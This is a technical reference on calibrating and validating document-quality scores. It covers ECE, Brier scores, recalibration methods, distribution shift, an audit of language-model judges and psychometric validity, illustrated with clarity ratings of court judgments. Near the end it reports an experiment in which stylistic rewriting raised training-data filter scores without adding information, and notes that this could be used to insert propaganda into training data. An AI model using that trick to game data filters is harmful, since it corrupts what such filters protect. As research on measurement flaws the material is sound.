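For ratings, a simple check is to fit a straight line that predicts the labels from the scores:

$$Y \approx a + bS$$

Calibrated scores give an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. The three judgments from the beginning of this reference, which law teachers rated 3, 4 and 5 and the model scored 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8, give an intercept of 0.33 and a slope of 1.67. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together, and a slope below 1 means that they are too far apart. The intercept is harder to interpret because it is the predicted label at a score of 0, which is not on the scale, so it helps to compare the averages as well. Here they are 2.2 for the scores and 4 for the ratings. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't prove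 calibration, since scores that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends can still produce them.

The line must predict labels from scores. If a perfectly calibrated score correlates with the labels at 0.7, a line that predicts scores from labels has a slope of $0.7^2$, or 0.49, and the publisher would wrongly conclude that the model compresses the scale.

For probabilities, the most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the documents into bins by score, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gap between score and outcome over the bins:

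$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\big|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ documents, $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them with the label 1. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Binning can hide errors because scores that are too low cancel out scores that are too high. Suppose one bin holds 50 judgments that score 0.62, of which 39 are clear, and 50 that score 0.78, of which 31 are clear. The average score is 0.70 and 70 of the 100 judgments are clear, so the bin adds nothing to the measured error. Yet every score is off by 0.16, and the lower-scoring judgments are clear more often than the higher-scoring ones.

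Errors can also cancel between kinds of document when results are pooled. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On questions with three to five options, Laya gave the option it chose an average probability of 0.63 and was right 69 percent of the time. On questions with twelve options, the average probability was 0.95 and Laya was right 72 percent of the time. The ECE over all 1,065 questions was only 0.073, but the average over the four kinds of question was 0.143. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a larger gap for Jev, a commercial model of the same type, when used to detect failures of AI alignment. The ECE was 0.047 over all the benchmarks together, but the median ECE within a benchmark was 0.168.

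Small samples, by contrast, tend to raise the ECE, because the share of clear documents in a bin varies by chance and every chance gap adds to the ECE. Khan and Misri measured an ECE of 0.154 on only 25 yes-or-no questions, but in their simulations a perfectly calibrated model could score as high as 0.195 on so few. The ECE also changes with the number of bins. Laya's average error over the four kinds of question was 0.133 with 5 bins and 0.156 with 20.

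A model that makes the same guess for every judgment can get a perfect ECE. If half the judgments in an archive are clear, a model that gives every judgment 0.5 has an ECE of 0. Suppose another model gives 0.9 to half the judgments, of which 80 percent are clear, and 0.3 to the other half, of which 20 percent are clear. Its ECE is 0.10, so it looks worse than the constant guess, but it has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.25.

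The Brier score gets this right because it also rewards separating clear documents from unclear ones. When all the documents in a bin have the same score, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of clear documents overall. For the useful model, the calibration error adds 0.01, the separation subtracts 0.09, and the last term, which depends only on the documents, is 0.25. It follows, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns, that a better Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration. The publisher should report both measures, preferably with the number of documents in each bin.

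### Turning an energy into a probability

An energy needs a conversion before anyone can check it as a probability. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$, to a set of labelled documents:

$$P(\text{clear} \mid x) = \sigma\big(-aE(x) + b\big)$$

The minus sign is there because a low energy means a good document. The usual way to choose $a$ and $b$ is to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled documents. Temperature scaling is simpler and uses a single positive number $T$ to compute $\sigma(-E(x)/T)$. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it.

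For a model that already returns probabilities, the same formulas apply with the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in place of $-E$. The log-odds of 0.7 are 0.85. Dividing 0.85 by a positive temperature gives a positive number, so temperature scaling cannot bring 0.7 below 0.5, let alone to the 0.45 that the law teachers found. Platt scaling can, since a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.05 turn 0.7 into 0.45 and 0.9 into 0.76. The intercept matters even more for energies that contain an arbitrary constant, because temperature scaling always turns an energy of 0 into a probability of 0.5.

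Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls as the original score rises. Suppose the publisher sorts 80 labelled judgments by energy into four groups of 20, from worst to best, and finds that 20, 50, 40 and 80 percent of them are clear. The drop from 50 to 40 violates the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a probability of 0.45. The four probabilities are then 0.20, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.80.

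More flexible methods also fit more of the noise. Khan and Misri fitted an isotonic curve for each kind of question. The curves' average error was 0.000 on the questions used to fit them but 0.108 on held-out questions. For temperature scaling, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.073. An ECE measured on the documents used to fit a correction is therefore very weak evidence of how well the correction works on other documents.

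None of these methods can repair a bad ranking. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. For two documents $A$ and $B$,

$$g(s_A) > g(s_B) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_A > s_B$$

so every pair stays in the same order, and rank agreement with the law teachers doesn't change. Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling are both strictly increasing. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses a pair. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts: recalibration corrects their scale and leaves the loss that comes from their ranking. If the clarity model can't tell clear judgments from obscure ones, the best that recalibration can do is to give them all nearly the same probability.

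The order can change if different kinds of document get different corrections. A publisher that lowers the scores of news articles and raises those of judgments will move judgments up a combined list, although the order within each genre stays the same. Separate thresholds have much the same effect. Khan and Misri looked for a threshold at which Laya's accepted answers would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. A single threshold on the original probabilities accepted only 6.9 percent of answers. A single threshold accepted 46.3 percent after a separate temperature correction for each kind of question, and separate thresholds accepted nearly as many, 45.4 percent, without any correction.

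### When only the share of clear documents changes

Recalibration usually needs labels from the new collection, but under label shift there is a shortcut.

Suppose the clarity model is calibrated on a batch of judgments of which half are clear, and the next batch is only 20 percent clear. In the first batch, documents that score 0.7 include 7 clear ones for every 3 unclear ones. Clear documents are now 0.4 times as common as before (0.2 instead of 0.5), and unclear ones are 1.6 times as common (0.8 instead of 0.5). The 7 clear documents become 2.8 and the 3 unclear ones become 4.8, so the right probability is $2.8/7.6$, or 0.37. In general, if the share of clear documents changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected probability is

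$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

This correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every document, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. The publisher can therefore test the assumption of label shift. If the old share of clear documents was 0.5, a fall to 0.26 would explain why only 45 of the 100 judgments that scored 0.7 were clear. With the same fall, 76 percent of the judgments that scored 0.9 should be clear. If law teachers find that only 50 percent of those are clear, label shift is not the whole explanation.

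The publisher may not know the new share of clear documents. A standard method, expectation–maximisation (EM), estimates it from the scores alone. EM starts with the old share, corrects every score for the current share, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, which are calibrated when half the documents are clear. In a new batch, 32 percent of documents score 0.8. The first estimate of the new share is the average score, 0.39. The next two estimates are 0.32 and 0.28, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.20. The final estimate is correct if the original scores were calibrated and label shift is the only change.

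Evidence for the method is mixed even when label shift is the only change. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five labelled datasets so that only the category proportions changed. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so they used its average prediction on an unlabelled sample in place of the old proportions. EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, where Jev had been worst calibrated. It made no statistically significant difference on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced ECE far more.

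A move to a new genre is much harder for EM, because it is not a pure label shift. EM treats any change in the scores as a change in the share of clear documents. If the model gives judgments low scores because of their long sentences, EM will estimate that few of them are clear and lower the scores further. *Just Ask Jev* reports a failure that may have a similar cause. EM made Jev's decisions worse, although the problem looks ideal for EM, since Jev ranked the cases within a benchmark well and its estimates of how common failures were were wrong.

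### Giving old labels new weights

Under covariate shift, a team can reuse its old labels by giving more weight to documents that resemble the new collection. If $\ell$ is any measure of error, such as the squared difference in the Brier score, then

$$E_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(S,Y)\big] = E_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(S,Y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

A document that is three times as common in the new collection as in the original counts three times in a weighted average. The team can use this average to estimate the model's error on the new collection, or to fit a Platt curve for it, without any new labels.

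One of the equation's two conditions is that labels are stable, so the same text deserves the same label in both collections. Court judgments break this condition when lawyers and science editors disagree about how clear a passage is, as they would if it kept repeating "the second defendant". If a few science articles repeat technical terms in the same way, importance weighting will give their low clarity ratings much more weight and make the correction worse for judgments.

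Weighting also requires every kind of document in the new collection to occur in the old one, because otherwise there is no labelled document to give extra weight to. No science article resembles a judgment that spends forty numbered paragraphs on the wording of a statute, so weighting can't show how well the model scores such a judgment.

Even a small overlap can leave too little evidence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labelled articles are long explainers of a legal dispute, and that 60 percent of the new collection resembles them. Each explainer gets a weight of 60 and each other article a weight of about 0.4. The usual measure of how much evidence remains is the effective sample size,

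$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is about 28 here. The publisher has 1,000 labels but roughly the precision of 28, and most of that comes from ten articles.

In practice nobody knows the densities, so a team trains a classifier to tell old documents from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a document the probability $c(x)$ of being new, the estimated weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. This weight estimates the density ratio, which is still hard to estimate for documents that the classifier has rarely seen.

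### An audit of corrections across domains

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested these corrections in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit published in September. They had 13 language models act as judges, each giving the probability that an answer to a question was correct. They used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, summarisation and general knowledge. In each transfer, they fitted a correction for one judge in one domain and applied it to the same judge in another. The main experiment had eight judges and therefore $8 \times 8 \times 7 = 448$ transfers. Four further judges, a larger commercial model and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.

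The table gives the main results. Its Brier scores are the original average of 0.414 plus the average change that Afrin and Shihab report.

| Correction | Source of the labels | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Temperature | 24 from the old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | 168 from seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the old domain | 0.336 | 33% |
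| Platt scaling | 24 from the old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 from the old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with EM for label shift | 24 from the old domain | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling transferred best, but only the temperature fitted to labels from the new domain beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 0.5. The original probabilities were so overconfident that pulling them towards 0.5 removed most of the error. Recalibration couldn't make the judges much more useful, because they ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 61 percent of the time.

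Corrections fitted on another domain tended to do more harm to better judges, though Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because there were few judges. The four further judges, which were larger, had an average Brier score of 0.299 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made that score slightly worse on average and did harm in 55 percent of transfers, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by 0.118. The larger commercial model showed the same pattern.

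Importance weighting made no difference. It did work in an artificial test that met both conditions, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, so the code was not at fault. In the typical transfer between real domains, the classifier separated old questions from new ones perfectly. Every old question then looked about equally unlike the new domain, so the weights were nearly equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A user who checked only the effective sample size would have wrongly concluded that the weighting was working well.

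Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains didn't overlap, at least in the words of the questions. This is surely right for programming and school mathematics. But the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier learned from only 40 questions at a time and wasn't tested on a held-out sample. With so few questions and so many word features, a classifier can often separate even two random samples from the same domain.

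EM helped in an artificial test where only the share of correct answers changed, but it worsened the average Brier score on the real domains, which evidently differed in other ways too.

The audit also found that similar shares of correct answers in the old and new domains are only weak evidence that the correction can be trusted. The difference between the two shares had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm done by Platt scaling, with a margin of error that included zero. On the second set of answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

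An example from the paper, adapted here to clarity, shows why the gap can't settle the question. A model gives half the judgments a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one court, 25 percent of the first half and 75 percent of the second are clear, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In another court the figures are reversed, and every score is wrong by 0.5. Half the judgments are clear in each court, so the accuracy gap between the courts is zero.

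A comparison of the average score with the share of clear documents is more informative, because the calibration error can never be smaller than the difference between the two:

$$E\big|\,P(Y=1 \mid S) - S\,\big| \;\ge\; \big|\,P(Y=1) - E[S]\,\big|$$

If judgments have an average score of 0.60 but only 35 percent are clear, the calibration error is at least 0.25. Scores can also be miscalibrated when the averages match exactly, as they do in the second court.

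Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction can guarantee calibration on a new domain without labels from it or some assumption about how it differs. Suppose the publisher knows only the text and score of a type of judgment, and either a quarter or three quarters of such judgments could be clear. Any probability the publisher chooses will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

The audit has limits. It used automatic rules instead of human raters to judge which answers were correct, and its domains were small. It also labeled answers only as correct or incorrect, and the results might differ for ratings from 1 to 5.

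### How much of an old correction survives

The audit compared domains that differed in many ways at once. In a November 2026 study, Khan and Misri changed only the surface of the text. They made several altered versions of questions from four of their test sets, with typing errors, the second half missing or everything in capital letters. Capitals did the most damage, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68 to 50 percent and raising its average calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260.

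The old correction, fitted to the normal text, lowered the error on capitals to 0.169, and a new one, fitted to the capitals, lowered it to 0.116. The old correction therefore achieved 63 percent of the new one's improvement. For a version of Laya with further training, the error on capitals was 0.202 before correction. The old correction lowered it to 0.160 and a new one to 0.091, so the old correction achieved only 38 percent of the new one's improvement.

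This is close to a pure covariate shift, because capital letters hardly ever change the right answer. It shows that a correction can stop working even when the labels stay the same. The new correction also didn't restore any of the lost accuracy. Khan and Misri's texts and labels came from language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to documents written by people.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a real change of source. A temperature fitted to synthetic questions lowered the ECE on other synthetic questions from 0.188 to 0.033. On a public dataset of user requests, the same temperature nearly doubled the cross-entropy loss, from 0.123 to 0.232.

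### Using shared questions to set a common scale

Another approach is to have a judge answer the same questions about every document and use the answers to put all the scores on one scale. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) did this for search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. A language model compared documents found for the same query, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. As with the summaries of different court judgments, these comparisons don't connect one query's scores with another's.

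The language model therefore also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether it was on the right topic to whether it treated the topic in depth. Schmidt and colleagues fitted the probability of a yes to question $c$ for a document with score $\theta$ under query $q$:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_q\theta + \alpha_q - \beta_c)\big)$$

Each question has a difficulty $\beta_c$ and a sharpness $\gamma_c$, which describes how sharply it separates documents. Both are the same for all queries. The constants $\alpha_q$ and $\tau_q$ shift and stretch the scores for each query to fit the answers. Since $\tau_q$ is positive, this never changes the order of the documents within a query.

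Calibration reduced the ECE against the judge's own answers to 0.017, from 0.371 when the raw scores were converted directly into probabilities. This is weak evidence that such an elaborate method is needed, because the method was fitted to those same answers and the raw scores were poorly calibrated to begin with. ECE was also a poor guide to which method was better. A plain logistic regression for each question, with no adjustment for the query, had an even lower ECE of 0.007, but its Brier score was worse on 97.8 percent of queries because it couldn't allow for queries with unusually good or bad documents.

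A separate check against human grades is more persuasive because the fit used no human ratings. Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades from 46 annotators, who did not see the scores. As a probability of relevance, the final score was well calibrated when "relevant" meant that an annotator would find the document at least useful (ECE 0.054), but poorly calibrated when it meant that the document was at least on topic (0.167) or that it answered the query's main question (0.187).

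The legal publisher would also have to decide whose opinion the score should predict before testing whether it is calibrated. A score of 0.7 might be the right probability that a practising lawyer would find a court judgment clear, but far too high for a first-year student.

### Calibration to a proxy label

The cheapest way to get labels for judgments is to ask the language model that rated the science articles. This can make the scores agree with the language model, but it can't make them agree with the law teachers. Let $L$ be the language model's label and $D$ the label that the dimension deserves. If the scores are perfectly calibrated to $L$, then

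$$E[D \mid S = s] = s + E[D - L \mid S = s]$$

The last term is the average error of the labels among documents with that score, and recalibrating to $L$ does not change it. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) points out that a test against a language model's labels can even penalise a model for being right where the language model is wrong.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* measured how copying a teacher model affects the cost of decisions about complaints. A student model trained on the teacher's probabilities made decisions about as costly as the teacher's. A simple scoring head on a frozen encoder, trained on actual outcomes, made decisions that cost 4.6 units less per 1,000 complaints than the teacher's.

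Clarity has no recorded outcome to train on, so the publisher depends on its raters. If it had asked the language model to label the 100 judgments that scored 0.7, and the model had called 70 of them clear, the calibration error measured against those labels would have been zero, even though the law teachers would still have found only 45 of them clear.

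## Testing whether a score tracks the named dimension

A model can be well calibrated without measuring clarity. If the clear judgments in an archive also tend to be the formal ones, a model that responds only to formality could give scores that match the law teachers' ratings on average. Whether the scores track clarity is a question of validity, which psychologists have debated for a century, mostly about tests of intelligence, personality and school achievement. The consensus definition of validity in the American professional standards, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The definition doesn't specify what evidence is enough, and the main theorists disagree about that.

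### What each theory would demand of a clarity energy

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed how to test measures of qualities for which no existing measure is good enough to serve as the standard. They imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who called one patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sign of rigidity than the test. They proposed placing the quality in a network of expected relations, some of them observable. A measure gains support as these expectations hold and loses it if they keep failing.

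For a clarity energy, the network might include the predictions that students will read low-energy judgments faster, answer more questions about them correctly and disagree less about what the court decided. Removing a step from the reasoning should raise the energy, but changing the court's name should not. Cronbach and Meehl insist that the network be specific enough for other people to accept or reject. If one user means clarity to lawyers and another means clarity to the public, a result that supports the model for the first may count against it for the second.

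A measure can also become better than the ratings that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched the sense of touch. They stopped treating touch as the standard when they found that thermometers gave much more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points. A clarity model could likewise become better than the law teachers' ratings, but showing this would take evidence comparable to the melting points, such as better predictions of what students understand, and not just disagreement with the teachers.

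Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a single judgment based on many kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using the scores. He names two main threats. A measure can be too narrow, as when a clarity model reads only the first 512 tokens and misses a contradiction on page 40, or too broad, as when it responds to something irrelevant such as formality. Suppose the publisher's casebook leaves out nearly every judgment from one region. Messick would call this a validity problem if the model penalises regional vocabulary, but a policy problem if those judgments really are harder to follow.

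Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks for an explicit argument that leads from the score to its interpretation and use. For the casebook, the argument might be that law teachers would rate a low-energy judgment as clear, that students understand such judgments better, and that a casebook should prefer judgments that students understand. The publisher then tests each step, starting with the most doubtful. Kane also holds that more ambitious claims need more support. Telling a judge that her writing is unclear would require much stronger evidence than drawing up a long list for an editor to read.

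Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it correlates with other attributes. For a clarity energy, this means showing that making a judgment clearer lowers its energy, and finding out which features of the text produce the change. If the judgments that are clear to lawyers are obscure to students, however, clarity may not exist as a single attribute that the energy could measure.

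Read literally, this definition is easy to satisfy. An energy that depends mostly on formality and very slightly on clarity would count as a valid measure of clarity, because variation in clarity still causes variation in the energy. Cronbach and Meehl avoid this problem by treating validity as a matter of degree.

The theories can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Suppose the model responds only to subheadings in the court whose clear writers also use them. Kane's approach could support a narrow use, such as choosing candidates from that court's existing archive, because the scores pick out judgments that teachers find clear. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the model doesn't measure clarity. The disagreement has little practical importance until the publisher moves to another court, where subheadings may have nothing to do with clear writing. Cronbach and Meehl similarly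 say that test users need general concepts to make predictions where nobody has measured the correlation.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these ideas to computing in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many systems are meant to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Much of the harm described as unfairness, they argue, comes from a mismatch between the quality and how the system measures it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach and colleagues distinguish between the broad concept, its explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. For the publisher, the concept is clarity, and the definition might be that a second-year law student can state the decision and the reasons for it after one reading. The instrument is the model, and the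 measurements are its energies. If a lawyer and a science editor disagree about whether a judgment is clear, they may be disagreeing about the definition, which no test of the model can settle.

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations and that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. Part of the difficulty, according to Trochim in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, is that their network idea came without a practical method. The tests below can provide one for a dimension model.

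### Agreement with criterion ratings

The obvious test is to compare the model's scores with law teachers' ratings of clarity. A rank correlation near zero would be strong evidence against the model, unless the teachers also disagreed with each other. It would also count against the model if a simple measure, such as average sentence length, matched the teachers' ratings just as well.

A moderate correlation is harder to interpret because errors in the ratings lower it. If the ratings have reliability $k$, and their errors are independent of the scores, even a perfect measure of clarity would correlate with the ratings at only $\sqrt{k}$. A correlation of 0.60 is therefore good when $k$ is 0.49, since the maximum is 0.70, but mediocre when $k$ is 0.90 and the maximum is 0.95.

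Clarity may be harder to rate consistently than other qualities. In the human ratings that Alam and colleagues collected, clarity had the lowest agreement of the four dimensions, at 0.80 on an index where 1 is perfect, and 0.68 for summaries. The publisher should therefore have several teachers make each judgment, and should report how well they agree.

### Clarity or formality?

A score that agrees closely with clarity ratings may still be measuring some other quality that accompanies clarity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore look for convergent evidence, that different methods of measuring the same quality agree, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different qualities do not agree closely. Their matrix shows the correlations among at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods.

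Suppose that law teachers rate 400 judgments for clarity and formality, and that the team has trained a formality model as well as its clarity model. Both models learned from ratings by the same language model. To make higher numbers mean more of the quality, the team uses minus the energy as the score. The correlations are:

| | Rated clarity | Rated formality | Clarity model |
|---|---|---|---|
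| Rated formality | 0.75 | | |
| Clarity model | 0.60 | 0.72 | |
| Formality model | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The clarity model's scores correlate more strongly with teachers' ratings of formality (0.72) than with their ratings of clarity (0.60), although the 0.60 would look like respectable convergent evidence on its own. The strongest correlation, 0.88, is with the formality model's scores. The two models are supposed to measure different qualities, but their scores correlate more strongly with each other than either model's scores do with the teachers' ratings of the quality it is meant to measure.

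Because clarity and formality go together in these judgments, the team needs to know whether the score follows clarity among judgments that are equally formal. A partial correlation estimates this. With $S$ for the score, $C$ for rated clarity and $F$ for rated formality, it is

$$r_{SC\cdot F} = \frac{r_{SC} - r_{SF}\,r_{CF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SF}^2)(1-r_{CF}^2)}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.72 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.72^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx 0.13$$

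The scores have almost no correlation with clarity when formality is held fixed, but their correlation with formality is still 0.51 when clarity is held fixed. Formality alone explains 52 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding clarity raises this by less than one percentage point.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a rougher calculation that would not have revealed the problem. In their example, a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant by definition, and at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task. Squaring these figures suggests that at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant and, tentatively, that at least 36 percent is relevant. The same calculation for the clarity model would also give at least 36 percent relevant variance. But it assumes that the two qualities are independent, and here the score also shares nearly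 all of that 36 percent with formality.

The figure of 0.13 is also uncertain. With 400 judgments, its margin of error is about 0.10, and errors in the ratings can move it in either direction. Correcting for those errors raises it to 0.23 if the clarity ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and the formality ratings are perfect, but lowers it to zero if the clarity ratings are perfect and the formality ratings have a reliability of 0.9.

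How the teachers gave their ratings matters even more. A teacher who rates both qualities in one sitting may let an impression of one affect the rating of the other. Suppose separate panels had produced a correlation of 0.50 between clarity and formality instead of 0.75, and the other two correlations had stayed the same. The partial correlation would then be 0.40, and the model would look much better. The publisher should therefore have separate panels rate clarity and formality.

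The calculation also assumes that formality is not part of clarity. Messick warns that calling something irrelevant can be contentious. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Formal wording in a judgment can specify exactly what a party must do, and some lawyers would count that as clarity. The publisher must decide whether formality is part of clarity when it defines the term. If it is, holding formality fixed would remove part of what the publisher wants to measure.

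### Editing one quality at a time

The documents already judged may include too few that are informal but clear, or formal but obscure, to separate clarity from formality. An editor can create such documents for a paired-edit test, in which the publisher scores two versions of the same document that differ in a known way.

To test whether the score tracks clarity, an editor can take 60 clearly written court judgments and change only how easy they are to follow, replacing names with ambiguous pronouns and putting conclusions before the facts they depend on, while keeping the length and formality the same. Law teachers who haven't seen the originals check that the edits worked. The model's energy should be higher for the edited version in most pairs. If it is higher in only 33 of 60, or 55 percent, the result is within the 13-point margin of error around the 50 percent expected by chance, and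 it counts strongly against the model.

Paired edits are especially convenient for energies. When the publisher subtracts one version's energy from the other's, any unknown constant that affects all judgments equally cancels, so the test works even if the energies of judgments and science articles are not comparable. Bakhtin and colleagues' energy models failed a test of this kind when they gave damaged Wikipedia passages better energies than the originals.

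The opposite kind of edit changes the style or layout of a judgment without changing its clarity. The editor adds subheadings, uses more formal words or adopts another court's layout, and the teachers confirm that the judgment is no easier or harder to follow. If the energy tracks clarity, it should hardly change. Suppose a one-point loss of rated clarity raises the energy by 0.2, while formal rewording lowers it by 0.6. A clerk could then keep a three-point loss of clarity from showing in the energy by making the language more formal.

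Both kinds of edit need a control if a language model does the editing, because the model's wording may itself affect the energy. As a control, the publisher can have the model rewrite each judgment without changing its clarity. If the average energy is −1.0 for the originals, −1.7 for these neutral rewrites and −1.9 for rewrites meant to be clearer, the added clarity accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.9 improvement.

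Cronbach and Meehl cite a similar distinction that the psychologist Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching. A rise in test scores after coaching supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning if the pupils' schoolwork also improves, but counts against it if only their test-taking improves. By the same reasoning, an edit that raises a document's score is evidence against the model only if it doesn't improve the document.

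### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz is a test of the second kind, but for educational value instead of clarity. They took 100,000 randomly chosen pages and told the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite each one, keeping every fact, name and date, adding nothing new, and staying within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu filter and two similar filters from Nvidia.

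| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

For FineWeb-Edu, the abstract gives about 7 percent instead of 6. The figures may have different denominators. Most pages fail the filter, so 6 percent or slightly more of all pages could be about 7 percent of the pages that had failed. Either figure is large for a filter that originally kept about 9 percent of the text it scored.

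The researchers tested the FineWeb-Edu filter on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every area. The agreement among the three filters is less convincing because they all use the same encoder and may share its weaknesses.

The share of newly admitted pages somewhat overstates the effect of Wikipedia's style. Any rewriting changes scores a little, and since most pages start below the threshold, even random changes would move more pages above it than below it. But random changes would not raise the average score, which rose clearly for every filter.

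Rewriting raised the scores of two of three example texts. The score of a page about an activity for teaching binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. An invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the FineWeb-Edu filter would now keep it. The new version of the review has a heading and calls the customer "a user", but it still mainly describes how someone enjoyed the tea.

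### Did the rewritten pages deserve higher scores?

A defender of the filter could object that rewriting improved the pages. This objection is serious because the FineWeb-Edu rubric explicitly rewards coherence and a clear, consistent style. If reorganizing a page makes it easier to learn from, the filter should give it a higher score.

The objection is much weaker for the tea review, because rewriting didn't make it any more relevant to the school curriculum. But the researchers chose their examples, and three pages are too few to show how often the rise was undeserved. Their human ratings don't show this either, because the researchers report no comparison of ratings for the same page before and after rewriting.

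Such a comparison would be fairly cheap. Teachers would rate a random sample of pages, each seeing only one version of any page and not knowing whether it was the original. If their average rating rose by 0.30, as the FineWeb-Edu score did, the experiment would reveal no average bias towards style. If it rose by 0.10, a third of the score's increase would be justified, and if it did not rise at all, the whole increase would be an error.

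A few hundred pages should be enough. If the difference between the two ratings of a page has a standard deviation of 1, 200 pages give a margin of error of 0.14, enough to tell a rise of 0.30 from no rise. Telling 0.30 from 0.10 with some confidence would take about 400 pages. The researchers should also compare the newly admitted pages separately, because the average rise could be justified even if most of the pages that crossed the threshold should not have.

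Even this would leave some doubt, because teachers, like filters, may score a document higher for its tidy encyclopedic layout. To settle it, researchers would have to give each version to a different group of pupils and test what each group learned.

Whatever the average is, the experiment shows that people can raise a page's score without adding information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that someone could exploit this to insert propaganda into training data. The result also fits Nait Saada and colleagues' finding that a filter's score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than of general quality.

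### Known groups and later outcomes

Another test is to compare groups that should score differently. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes towards the church on which church members and people who didn't attend church scored differently. The scale was meant to measure attitude rather than attendance, but finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on it.

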